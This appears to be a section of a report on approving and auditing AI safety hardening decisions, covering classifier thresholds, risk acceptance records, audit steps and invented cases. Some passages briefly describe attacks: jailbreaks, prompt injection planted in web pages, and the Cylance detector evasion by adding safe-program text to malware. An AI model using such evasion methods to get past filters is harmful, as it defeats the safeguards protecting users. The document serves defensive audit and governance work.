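A full validation before every threshold change would be too slow if attackers were already using a new jailbreak. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that use machine learning. Normally, a manufacturer needs the agency's permission before making a significant change. However, the manufacturer can describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

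In the plan's three parts, the manufacturer describes the planned modifications, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. This assessment compares the modified device with the unmodified one, so the manufacturer has to provide a baseline. If a modification fails the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can't introduce it under the plan.

A plan for a safety classifier could work in the same way. For example, with invented limits, the approver might let engineers move the threshold as long as the classifier still catches at least 95% of a fixed set of attacks and blocks no more than 0.5% of harmless requests overall and 3% in any profession. Within these limits, engineers could respond to an attack the same afternoon. In an emergency, the plan could let them exceed the limits on blocking harmless requests for ten days, after which they would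 have to restore the old setting or ask for approval.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect because attackers change their methods in response to a defence, whereas a manufacturer can usually test a changed device on patients much like those who will use it. An attack set that was adequate in January may be too easy by June, so the engineers could pass every test while protection got worse. The plan would need a rule for adding new attacks to the set.

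### What the approver can choose from

An approver can't tell whether a proposed safeguard's drawbacks are reasonable without seeing the alternatives. At least six options are worth considering, and a developer can combine several of them.

| Option | Where it suits | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Harden the model | Others can run the weights without the developer's filters | Possibly accuracy or reasoning, for every user |
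| Add a filter | The developer runs the model and expects new attacks | Harmless requests and computing time |
| Restrict access | Few people need the dangerous ability, and the developer can check who they are | Legitimate users who can't pass the check |
| Redesign the system | The attacker controls what the model reads but not the software around it | Tasks that the new design can't do |
| Delay | A better safeguard is close, or the harm would be irreversible | The model's benefits in the meantime |
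| Accept the risk | Attacks are rare or do little damage | Protection for those whom successful attacks harm |

A company has more reason to leave out delay than any other option. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The current version requires delay only in some circumstances, for example if Anthropic has a clear lead in building a highly capable model. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. The company can still choose to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures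 could keep up.

### The case against robust machine learning

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should consider other options before they harden a model. They say that attacks on machine-learning models are unlikely in most businesses and that ordinary design choices often remove the danger more cheaply.

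They support this with a simple model of costs. Let *A* be the undefended model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost to hardening, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. They assume that every attack fools the undefended model, and that the hardened model handles attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. Leaving aside the price of training, hardening is worthwhile if

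$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) > c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the damage that hardening prevents, and the right side is the damage from additional ordinary mistakes. If both kinds of error are equally damaging, the condition simplifies to *z* < *pA*. In the paper's example, a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, so hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 points.

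Few of the hardened image classifiers come close to that. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network seems to have lost 7.9 points of accuracy, so attacks would have to make up about 8% of its inputs for hardening to break even. That figure assumes a perfect defence, but the network classified only 45.8% of attacked images correctly under the 20-step attack, which raises the break-even point to about 15%.

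The result changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the same network is worth hardening once about one in 580 of its inputs is an attack. Raff and colleagues recognise this. A customer who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad.

Two details of their argument are weaker, though neither affects the basic comparison. They say that training a robust model takes 100 to over 1,000 times the usual amount of computing, but they cite Mądry and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 method takes only about eight times as many passes through the network. They also say that hardening helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but the left side of their formula grows with *A*, which implies the opposite.

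Their alternatives mostly make attacks harder to carry out or less useful:

- A company can require a credit card or an access key before anyone uses the model.
- It can add rules written by people, which an attacker would have to satisfy as well.
- It can retrain the model every quarter, so that an attack built for the old version may stop working.
- It can have experts check a random sample of the model's decisions, which gives an estimate of *p*.

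The random checks are especially useful because the calculation depends on *p*, which few companies know. If experts checked 3,000 random inputs and found no attacks, *p* would probably be below 0.1%. That would be enough to decide against hardening in the example with a 0.17% break-even point, provided the experts can recognise attacks.

Raff and colleagues also review well-known attacks that people describe as realistic. In one, researchers attached a printed paper pattern to a hat to defeat face recognition. An operator could crop out the pattern, and a person wearing it would attract attention. In another, a company had left its face-recognition code and training data open to anyone, so basic security would have prevented the problem.

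### Where attackers can reach the model

The argument does not hold in all of Raff and colleagues' own cases. Cylance sold antivirus software that used machine learning to detect malicious files and a list of safe programs to prevent false alarms. Because the software ran on customers' computers, researchers could take it apart, find text associated with the safe programs and add it to malicious files, which the detector then classified as safe. A sign-up check would not have helped, since the attacker only had to buy the product. Raff and colleagues conclude that robust machine learning was one of the few workable answers.

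Language models with public weights are in the same position. Filters can't protect them, so the developer can only harden the weights, which retraining may undo, or withhold them.

Hosted chat assistants are a harder case. Attackers can't see the weights, but they can send many requests and learn from the answers, and Raff and colleagues class this kind of attack as realistic. Identity checks and rate limits make these attacks harder, but they do little against indirect prompt injection, because an attacker can plant an instruction in a web page without having an account. Redesigning the agent fits the spirit of Raff and colleagues' advice, but CaMeL, a design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, completed none of the AgentDyn tasks.

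The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, but attackers respond to what they find. An undefended model may receive few attacks until somebody posts a working jailbreak, and then receive thousands. For biological weapons, *c*ₐ is so large and uncertain that no random sample could show that *p* is low enough. The argument is most convincing for a company that uses a model to sort its own invoices, and least convincing for a developer that offers a very capable model to the public.

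### More than a signature

Whichever option the approver picks, some attacks will still succeed, and someone has to accept that residual risk. Suppose a company adds a filter to its coding assistant to catch instructions planted in web pages. A manager could sign a form with the words "residual risk acceptable", which would tell a later reader almost nothing. A proper acceptance might read like this (the details are invented):

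> In our tests, the filter lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 9% to 2%. It interrupted 0.8% of harmless tasks overall and 4% of those from security engineers. Asking users to confirm every command stopped as many attacks but interrupted a third of tasks. Removing web access stopped all attacks but made the assistant useless for a fifth of customers. The head of engineering accepts the filter until 1 June, or until the model or filter changes. If it interrupts more than 1.5% of harmless tasks in any week, we will restore the previous version and remove web access until we fix the filter. The head of security disagreed and wanted to remove web access immediately, because the remaining attacks could expose customers' passwords.

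Listing the alternatives lets a reader judge whether 0.8% was reasonable to accept. If none are listed, the manager may have accepted the filter because nobody mentioned another option. Each alternative also needs figures, because a team that wants its own proposal approved can easily list two absurd alternatives beside it.

The person who accepts the risk also needs the authority to choose one of those alternatives. An engineer who can change a threshold but can't postpone the release isn't really accepting the risk of releasing. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer clearly have this authority. A harder problem is that a developer may accept a risk of catastrophe on behalf of people who never agreed to it, whereas a bank that accepts a model's risk mostly stands to lose its own money. Developers therefore have a good reason to involve people outside management,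 as Anthropic does when it justifies a release by comparison with its competitors.

Conditions on an approval commit the company to act if the evidence changes. They work only if someone measures the relevant number and knows what to do when it crosses the limit, so a statement such as "We will monitor the situation" is too vague to commit anyone to act.

If an approval has an expiry date, the company has to review it even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. Anthropic's "temporarily wider" safety margin for Claude Opus 5.5 would be easier to trust with such a date. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports help, but under its policy an earlier approval doesn't lapse if the next report is late. Companies can also move the dates. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one set of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months. Its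 reason, that rushed tests are worse, is sensible, but a company could use it to postpone any review.

Recorded dissent shows that the approver heard the best argument against the decision. Anthropic sends internal criticism to the approvers and then to the board, though its policy doesn't require the approvers to answer it. Outside criticism can come much later. On 5 November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic could redact private information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

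That disagreement is about automated research, not filters, but an acceptance record should preserve objections of this kind. Under its policy, Anthropic sends a report for compulsory outside review within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has normally approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move outside review ahead of the board's. Until it does, the record should date each objection so that readers can tell which ones the approvers had seen when they signed.

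## What an auditor should check

An auditor has to check that each approval matches the running system, then test the numbers the approver relied on. A company can have a careful, signed approval for a filter it replaced months ago, or for an accuracy loss its engineers measured against the wrong model.

The tracing has seven steps, which are easiest to do in this order:

| Step | Sufficient evidence | Weak evidence | Failure |
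|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the hardening changes | Automatic deployment logs for every product | A list from the team that built the defences | A change went live without an approval |
| 2. Match the approval to the running system | Identical file fingerprints, and matching behaviour in live tests | A version name or a verbal assurance | Different weights, classifier or threshold |
| 3. Check the dates | Automatic timestamps showing results, then approval, then release | A date typed into the document | The company approved the change after release |
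| 4. Check authority and independence | A written delegation of authority from that time, and an approver outside the building team | A senior job title | The team approved its own work, or the approver could not have stopped the release |
| 5. Check the alternatives | Dated test results for the rejected options | Options without figures | Nobody considered another option before the decision |
| 6. Check conditions and expiry | Monitoring data, and proof that staff acted when a limit was crossed | A promise to monitor | The approval expired or a limit was crossed, and nobody acted |
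| 7. Check later retunings | Every setting stayed within the approved range or got a new approval | A summary of "minor updates" | Small changes added up to a large one that nobody approved |

### Starting from the deployment log

The auditor should start from the deployment log, the automatic record of which software and settings the company put into use and when, and look for an approval for each entry. The approval file contains only the changes that somebody submitted for approval, so a sample from it would miss any that went live without being submitted.

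Engineers may not have labelled these entries as hardening, so the auditor has to pick them out. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework for securing AI systems, divides a system into its operating environment, software platform, model and data, and hardening can happen in any of them. For example, a company might limit network traffic, install a filter, train the model against attacks or remove dangerous material from the training data. The list should also include changes to the system prompt or to the rules for choosing which model answers, and the removal of any defence.

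The audit also has to cover every product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns about "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's best-known system and miss a riskier one, such as a version for a single customer or an internal tool with broader permissions.

A random sample is usually enough if the list is long. Suppose the log contains 60 hardening changes, six of which were never approved. An auditor who picks 20 at random has about a 92% chance of including at least one of the six. The auditor should choose the sample and add any especially large changes to it.

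Logs can be incomplete too. If the share of blocked requests doubled on a day with no recorded change, either users behaved differently or something is missing from the log. The auditor should also look for approvals without a matching deployment, which may mean that the company never installed the defence.

### Matching the approval to what is running

A file's cryptographic fingerprint is a short code calculated from its contents, and changing a single character of the file changes the code. If the approval includes fingerprints of the weights, the classifier and the settings, the auditor can recalculate them from the files on the machines that serve customers and check that they match. A version name is much weaker evidence because an engineer can edit a file and keep its name.

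The auditor should sample machines from different regions, customer groups and hours, because checking one machine once can miss "configuration drift". Brundage and colleagues describe this as a company keeping the same model but changing the system around it. The company might relax a filter's threshold, swap in another classifier, or send some users to a different model at certain times of day.

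An auditor can confirm the match by testing the product from outside. Suppose the approved threshold is 0.70. The auditor runs harmless requests through the approved classifier, picks some that score between 0.60 and 0.69, and sends them to the live product from an ordinary customer account. If the product blocks them, the company is using a different threshold or classifier, or has added another filter. For the model itself, Brundage and colleagues suggest developing statistical signatures that would let auditors confirm that the deployed model is the one they examined.

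### Dates, authority and independence

The approver should have signed after the test results came in and before the first live traffic. If results arrived after the signature, the approver can't have used them, even if both are now in the same folder.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for auditors who work inside a company. If documents are missing, it allows the auditor to write them or require the product team to write them retroactively. This is useful when the aim is to improve a product before launch. But a document written after an approval can't prove what the approver knew at the time, so it should carry its real date, and the auditor should treat it as a recollection.

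If a company lets engineers tighten a filter in an emergency and get approval afterwards, the auditor should check that this rule existed before the emergency and that the approval came within the rule's deadline.

To establish that the approver had authority, the auditor needs the delegation that was in force on the day of the approval, because job titles and powers change. It also helps to interview the approver. Raji and colleagues recommend interviewing people close to the development work, and they warn that yes-or-no questions can turn a checklist into box-ticking. For that reason, "What would have happened if you had refused?" is a better question than "Did you have the authority to refuse?"

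The auditor should also compare the full test results with what the approver received. If the engineers measured a 4% false alarm rate for nurses but sent the approver only the 0.5% average, the approval was uninformed. It's also a bad sign if the approver first opened an 80-page file two minutes before signing it.

An approver is independent if they don't report to the head of the team that built the defence and their pay doesn't depend on its release. A company with ten employees may have nobody who meets both conditions, in which case it should write down the conflict and ask an outsider to review the decision.

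### Alternatives, conditions and later changes

A proper risk acceptance lists the alternatives, the conditions and an expiry date, and the auditor has to find out whether these were real. Test results for the alternatives should predate the decision. Repeating the test of one rejected alternative is worthwhile, because a team can make its own proposal look good by configuring the alternative badly.

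To check the conditions of an approval, the auditor should recalculate the monitored number from raw logs rather than rely on the company's dashboard. If the company agreed to restore the old filter whenever the new one interrupted more than 1.5% of harmless tasks in a week, the auditor can calculate the rate for several weeks, including the worst ones, and check whether staff restored the old filter when the rate exceeded the limit. It is fine if the rate never exceeded the limit, as long as someone was measuring it.

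An auditor should compare each later retuning with the setting that the approver originally accepted. Raji and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who pointed out that decisions can each be right in their own narrow context and still cause a failure together. Suppose engineers can make a change without approval if it raises the false alarm rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Five changes of 0.1 points would all qualify, but together they would double a rate of 0.5%, and an auditor who compared each setting only with the previous one would find nothing wrong.

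### An invented case: the 1.2-point loss

The company and figures in this case are invented. The company uses an image classifier to sort photographs of damaged parcels into ten types of damage. It hardened this year's version because some customers submit altered photographs. An engineer wrote in the approval note that hardening had lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, from 89.2% to 88.0%.

The 89.2% came from last year's model. This year's network has a better design and more training data, so the auditor asks the company to train the same network on the same data without hardening. This undefended model scores 93.1%. Hardening therefore lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, of which the better design and extra data offset 3.9. For every million parcels, the hardened model makes about 51,000 more mistakes than the undefended one, compared with the 12,000 implied by the note.

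The engineer subtracted correctly, but the result measured the effect of the upgrade, not the hardening. When Bunzel compared hardened image classifiers with undefended ones of the same architecture, no hardened model exceeded its match's accuracy by more than 0.4 points. If a trade-off record shows a larger gain in clean accuracy, or almost no loss, the auditor should check the baseline first.

Next, the auditor checks whether the 5.1 points could be due to the choice of test images. Both models classified the same 10,000 photographs, which neither had seen in training:

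| | Hardened model right | Hardened model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model right | 8,550 | 760 |
| Undefended model wrong | 250 | 440 |

Only the photographs on which the models differ affect the size of the loss. Let *b* be the 760 that only the undefended model got right, *c* the 250 that only the hardened model got right, and *n* the total. The loss and its 95% confidence interval are

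$$\frac{b-c}{n}\ \pm\ 1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

This gives a loss of 5.1 ± 0.6 points, or about 4.5 to 5.7. If the auditor had only the two accuracy scores and treated them as coming from separate sets of photographs, the interval would widen to about 4.3 to 5.9. A loss of 1.2 points is not plausible under either interval.

The interval covers only the variation from the random choice of test photographs. Training the same network twice from different random starting points also gives slightly different scores, so the company should train several pairs of models if it can afford to. This variation can be large for language models. In the safety-tax experiments by Xie and colleagues, two apparently identical runs differed by more than ten points.

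### Who bears the loss

The auditor should break the 5.1 points down by type of damage. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of each type, and water damage accounts for 310 of the 760 losses but only 10 of the 250 gains. Accuracy on water damage has then fallen by 30 points, while the average loss on the other nine types is 2.3 points. A company that uses the classifier to reject claims would be treating customers with water-damaged parcels very badly.

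For a chat assistant, the auditor would break the results down by language, profession and subject. The auditor should choose the groups before seeing the results, because some group will look worse by chance. If hardening had no effect and the auditor compared 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about one would show a "significant" change. Retesting the worst-looking group on new data usually shows whether the change is real.

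The test data also need protection, because the scores will be too high if engineers used the test photographs to choose the training settings. The safest test data are examples the auditor collected, or traffic from after the approval. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without permission. They also suggest including canary data, recognisable markers that could later show whether a company had trained on the material.

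### Counting rare false alarms

A parcel classifier makes enough mistakes that 10,000 photographs are plenty to measure its error rate. A good safety classifier may block only one harmless request in 2,000, a false alarm rate of 0.05%. An auditor who tests it on 10,000 harmless requests would expect five false alarms but could see one or ten by chance, so the measured rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.1%.

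To measure a rate *p* to within a margin *E* with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a sample of about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{E^2}$$

For a rate of 0.05% and a margin of 0.01 percentage points, *p* is 0.0005 and *E* is 0.0001, so *n* is about 192,000 harmless requests. These would include about 96 false alarms. Halving the margin would take four times as many requests.

The auditor doesn't have to read all 192,000 requests. If they come from real traffic and harmful requests are very rare, the total is close enough to the number of harmless ones. The auditor then only needs to read the hundred or so that the classifier blocked and decide which were harmless. This method can't be used to count missed attacks, because those would be among the allowed requests, which the auditor doesn't read.

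The calculation assumes that the requests are independent. If 500 people sent all 192,000 requests, and one of them was a toxicologist who repeated a blocked question forty times, the sample would give much less information than 192,000 independent requests. Sampling one request per user avoids this problem. A small profession also needs its own sample. If nurses make up 0.1% of users, for example, a general sample of 192,000 would include only about 192 requests from them.

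### Refusals and fallbacks

If a product sends blocked requests to a weaker model, the auditor should score the same harmless tasks in three ways. Here are the results for an invented assistant:

| Setting | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Filter off | 80% |
| Filter on, weaker model's answers counted | 77% |
| Filter on, every blocked task scored as a failure | 62% |

Customers with fallback lose 3 points, and customers who get refusals lose 18. A company that reported only the 77% would hide the larger loss, and one that reported only the 62% would overstate the loss for customers with fallback. Nobody can calculate either loss without the first row, which the outside tests of Claude Fable 5 lacked.

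### Testing the claimed benefit

The approver of the parcel classifier also needed to know how much protection the company gained for the accuracy it lost. Suppose the engineer's note gave a robust accuracy of 52% and the undefended model scored zero under attack. On the engineer's figures, the company gained 43 points of robustness for each point of accuracy lost. If the auditor finds a better attack that lowers robust accuracy to 44%, the gain on the auditor's figures is under 9 points for each point lost. The defense may still be worthwhile, but the trade-off is much less favorable than the one the engineer reported.

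The auditor should first find out who designed the attacks, whether they knew how the defence worked and how many attempts they made. Results from a fixed list of old jailbreaks are weak evidence, especially if the developer trained against the same list. An adaptive attack by someone outside the development team provides much better evidence. If the product has a filter, the attack has to target the filter and the model together, because a prompt that gets past the filter is useless to an attacker if the model then refuses.

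Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down the questions, measures and pass marks before the tests begin, as scientists do when they preregister a study. Otherwise, an auditor who tries thirty attacks can choose to report a result that makes the system look strong or one that makes it look weak. Brundage and colleagues also say that loosely structured attempts to break a system remain essential for finding new weaknesses, so the report should label which results came from planned tests and which from exploration.

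### The access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that most audits of leading AI systems have given auditors too little access, usually little more than black-box access (sending requests and reading the answers). White-box access to the model's weights would let an auditor run stronger attacks and retrain the model to look for hidden abilities. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information such as documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

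An auditor with only black-box access couldn't do most of this audit. Casper and colleagues point out that such access doesn't let an auditor study a filter separately from the rest of the system, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the filter or the model had refused a request. The auditor also couldn't see the dates, alternatives and conditions of an approval.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access. It argues that such access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. That is a good reason to include live tests, since the weights an auditor examines in a secure room may be ones that no customer uses. But the paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice.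 A company that recognised the auditor's account could give it different settings, so the auditor should use an ordinary customer account. The two papers are compatible, and an audit of a hardening decision needs both kinds of evidence.

Companies reasonably worry that auditors might leak their weights or help attackers. Casper and colleagues describe a way for an auditor to run any test on a model without being able to copy it. Brundage and colleagues add other precautions, such as working on the company's premises or showing certain files to only part of the audit team. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, they say, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion. Under that rule, a missing timestamp in this audit would count against the company instead of being left out of the report.

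Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance for how far readers can trust an audit. They consider the highest two not yet feasible, so the lower two are the relevant ones here.

| | Limited assurance | Moderate assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Usually a few weeks | Months |
| Main evidence | Live tests, and company statements taken largely on trust | Direct checks of records, systems and staff accounts |
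| Decision records | A few, about one system | Release checklists, escalation logs and decisions |
| Match with the deployed system | Not listed | Verified |
| Rough price | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more |

The prices are loose estimates. The procedure in this section requires moderate assurance for each decision it examines, though a company could make it cheaper by examining only one or two important changes. The auditor would probably still miss a sophisticated fraud, because moderate assurance assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor.

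Even a limited-assurance audit normally lets the auditor switch safety classifiers on and off, which Anthropic's rule for outside evaluations doesn't allow. Anthropic could make an exception for auditors who work on its premises, or run the tests itself while the auditor watches.

### Who should do the audit

Internal auditors are often better placed than external ones to find problems early, because they can see unfinished models and training data. They can also recommend abandoning a product before anyone uses it. But Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. An employee who finds that the chief executive approved a filter based on faulty figures has an obvious reason to soften the report.

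Outside auditors also have conflicts of interest if the company pays them. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and require a waiting period when people move between auditors and AI companies. In other industries, a client who provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income can be considered a threat to the auditor's independence. Specialist auditors may struggle to stay under such a limit because there are so few leading AI companies.

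A sensible division of work would be for internal auditors to check every significant change before release, and for outside auditors to repeat a random sample of those checks each year. Repeating the checks would test the internal audit as well as the filters.

An independent auditor is of little use without the competence to assess AI systems. Kressel and colleagues warn that security assessors whose methods come from traditional computer systems may miss threats specific to AI. Such an assessor might confirm that a manager signed the parcel company's note, that the file was encrypted and that access was restricted, without checking how the 89.2% was obtained.

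ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI (ISO, 2025). It covers impartiality, conflicts of interest, technical competence, the time an audit should take, checks between audits, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. According to ISO, certifiers can also use it within broader schemes for AI products and services.

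This should make certificates more reliable, but they cover a company's management system, not a particular model. A certifier could correctly conclude, without checking the 1.2-point figure, that the parcel company has a sound procedure for accepting risks. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore some evidence that approvals exist but very weak evidence that any one of them is accurate.

### What real audits have found

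Little published evidence shows how well companies keep these records. Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments of leading AI companies up to December 2025 and concluded that full auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. Most assessors tested what models could do and, increasingly, how they tended to behave. Few examined safeguards or how companies made decisions. Assessments were also one-off, and companies often changed their systems afterwards without having them reassessed.

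Their summary mentions no audit that traced a hardening trade-off from measurement through approval to the running system. Such audits may exist unpublished, because assessors usually work under confidential contracts. Raji and colleagues illustrate their procedure with two hypothetical clients, so they report no findings from real records.

The closest examples are reviews of companies' safety arguments. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the limited level. METR's later review of the August 2026 Risk Report was of the same kind, but it didn't cover the approval of filters.

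People rechecking their own work found the mislabelled results in Anthropic's earlier system cards and the baseline error that Bunzel corrected, which suggests that auditors would find mistakes too. Nobody knows how common such errors are in internal approval files, or how often approvals are late or missing.

### What an audit can conclude

An audit can establish that an approver saw accurate figures and had both real alternatives and the authority to choose them, and that the company then did what the approver had agreed to, but these findings don't show that the decision was right.

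Whether a hardening measure is worth its drawbacks depends on what the organisation values. Raji and colleagues make the same point about choosing between reducing false positives and reducing false negatives. A hospital and a games company could reasonably make opposite decisions about a filter based on identical figures. An auditor can check that each organisation gave its reasons and that the figures support them, but has no special authority to overrule either decision.

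In the parcel case, the auditor should report that the approval was uninformed, because the manager accepted a loss of 1.2 points and the real loss was 5.1. The auditor shouldn't report that 5.1 points is too much, because the manager might accept that loss if fraudsters submit thousands of altered photographs a month. The company should give the manager the correct figures, including the 30-point loss on water damage and the lower robust accuracy, and ask for a new decision.

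Readers may expect more than this. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent gap in financial auditing between the public, who tend to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, and auditors, who promise much less. To avoid the same misunderstanding, an auditor could write a conclusion like this one (also invented):

> We examined 20 of the 60 hardening changes made between January and June. For 17 of them, an authorised person approved the change before release, using figures that we could reproduce. One change had no approval, and two approvals used the wrong baseline. The thresholds in use on 30 June matched the approved ones in every region we sampled. We did not assess whether the company should have accepted these losses. This conclusion no longer applies if the company changes the model, replaces a classifier or moves a threshold outside its approved range.

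The last sentence follows a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that every audit state the conditions it depends on and automatically become invalid when they change. If engineers adjust a filter every week, its audit could become invalid within days, so the company would need automatic monitoring to tell customers whether the audit still applied.
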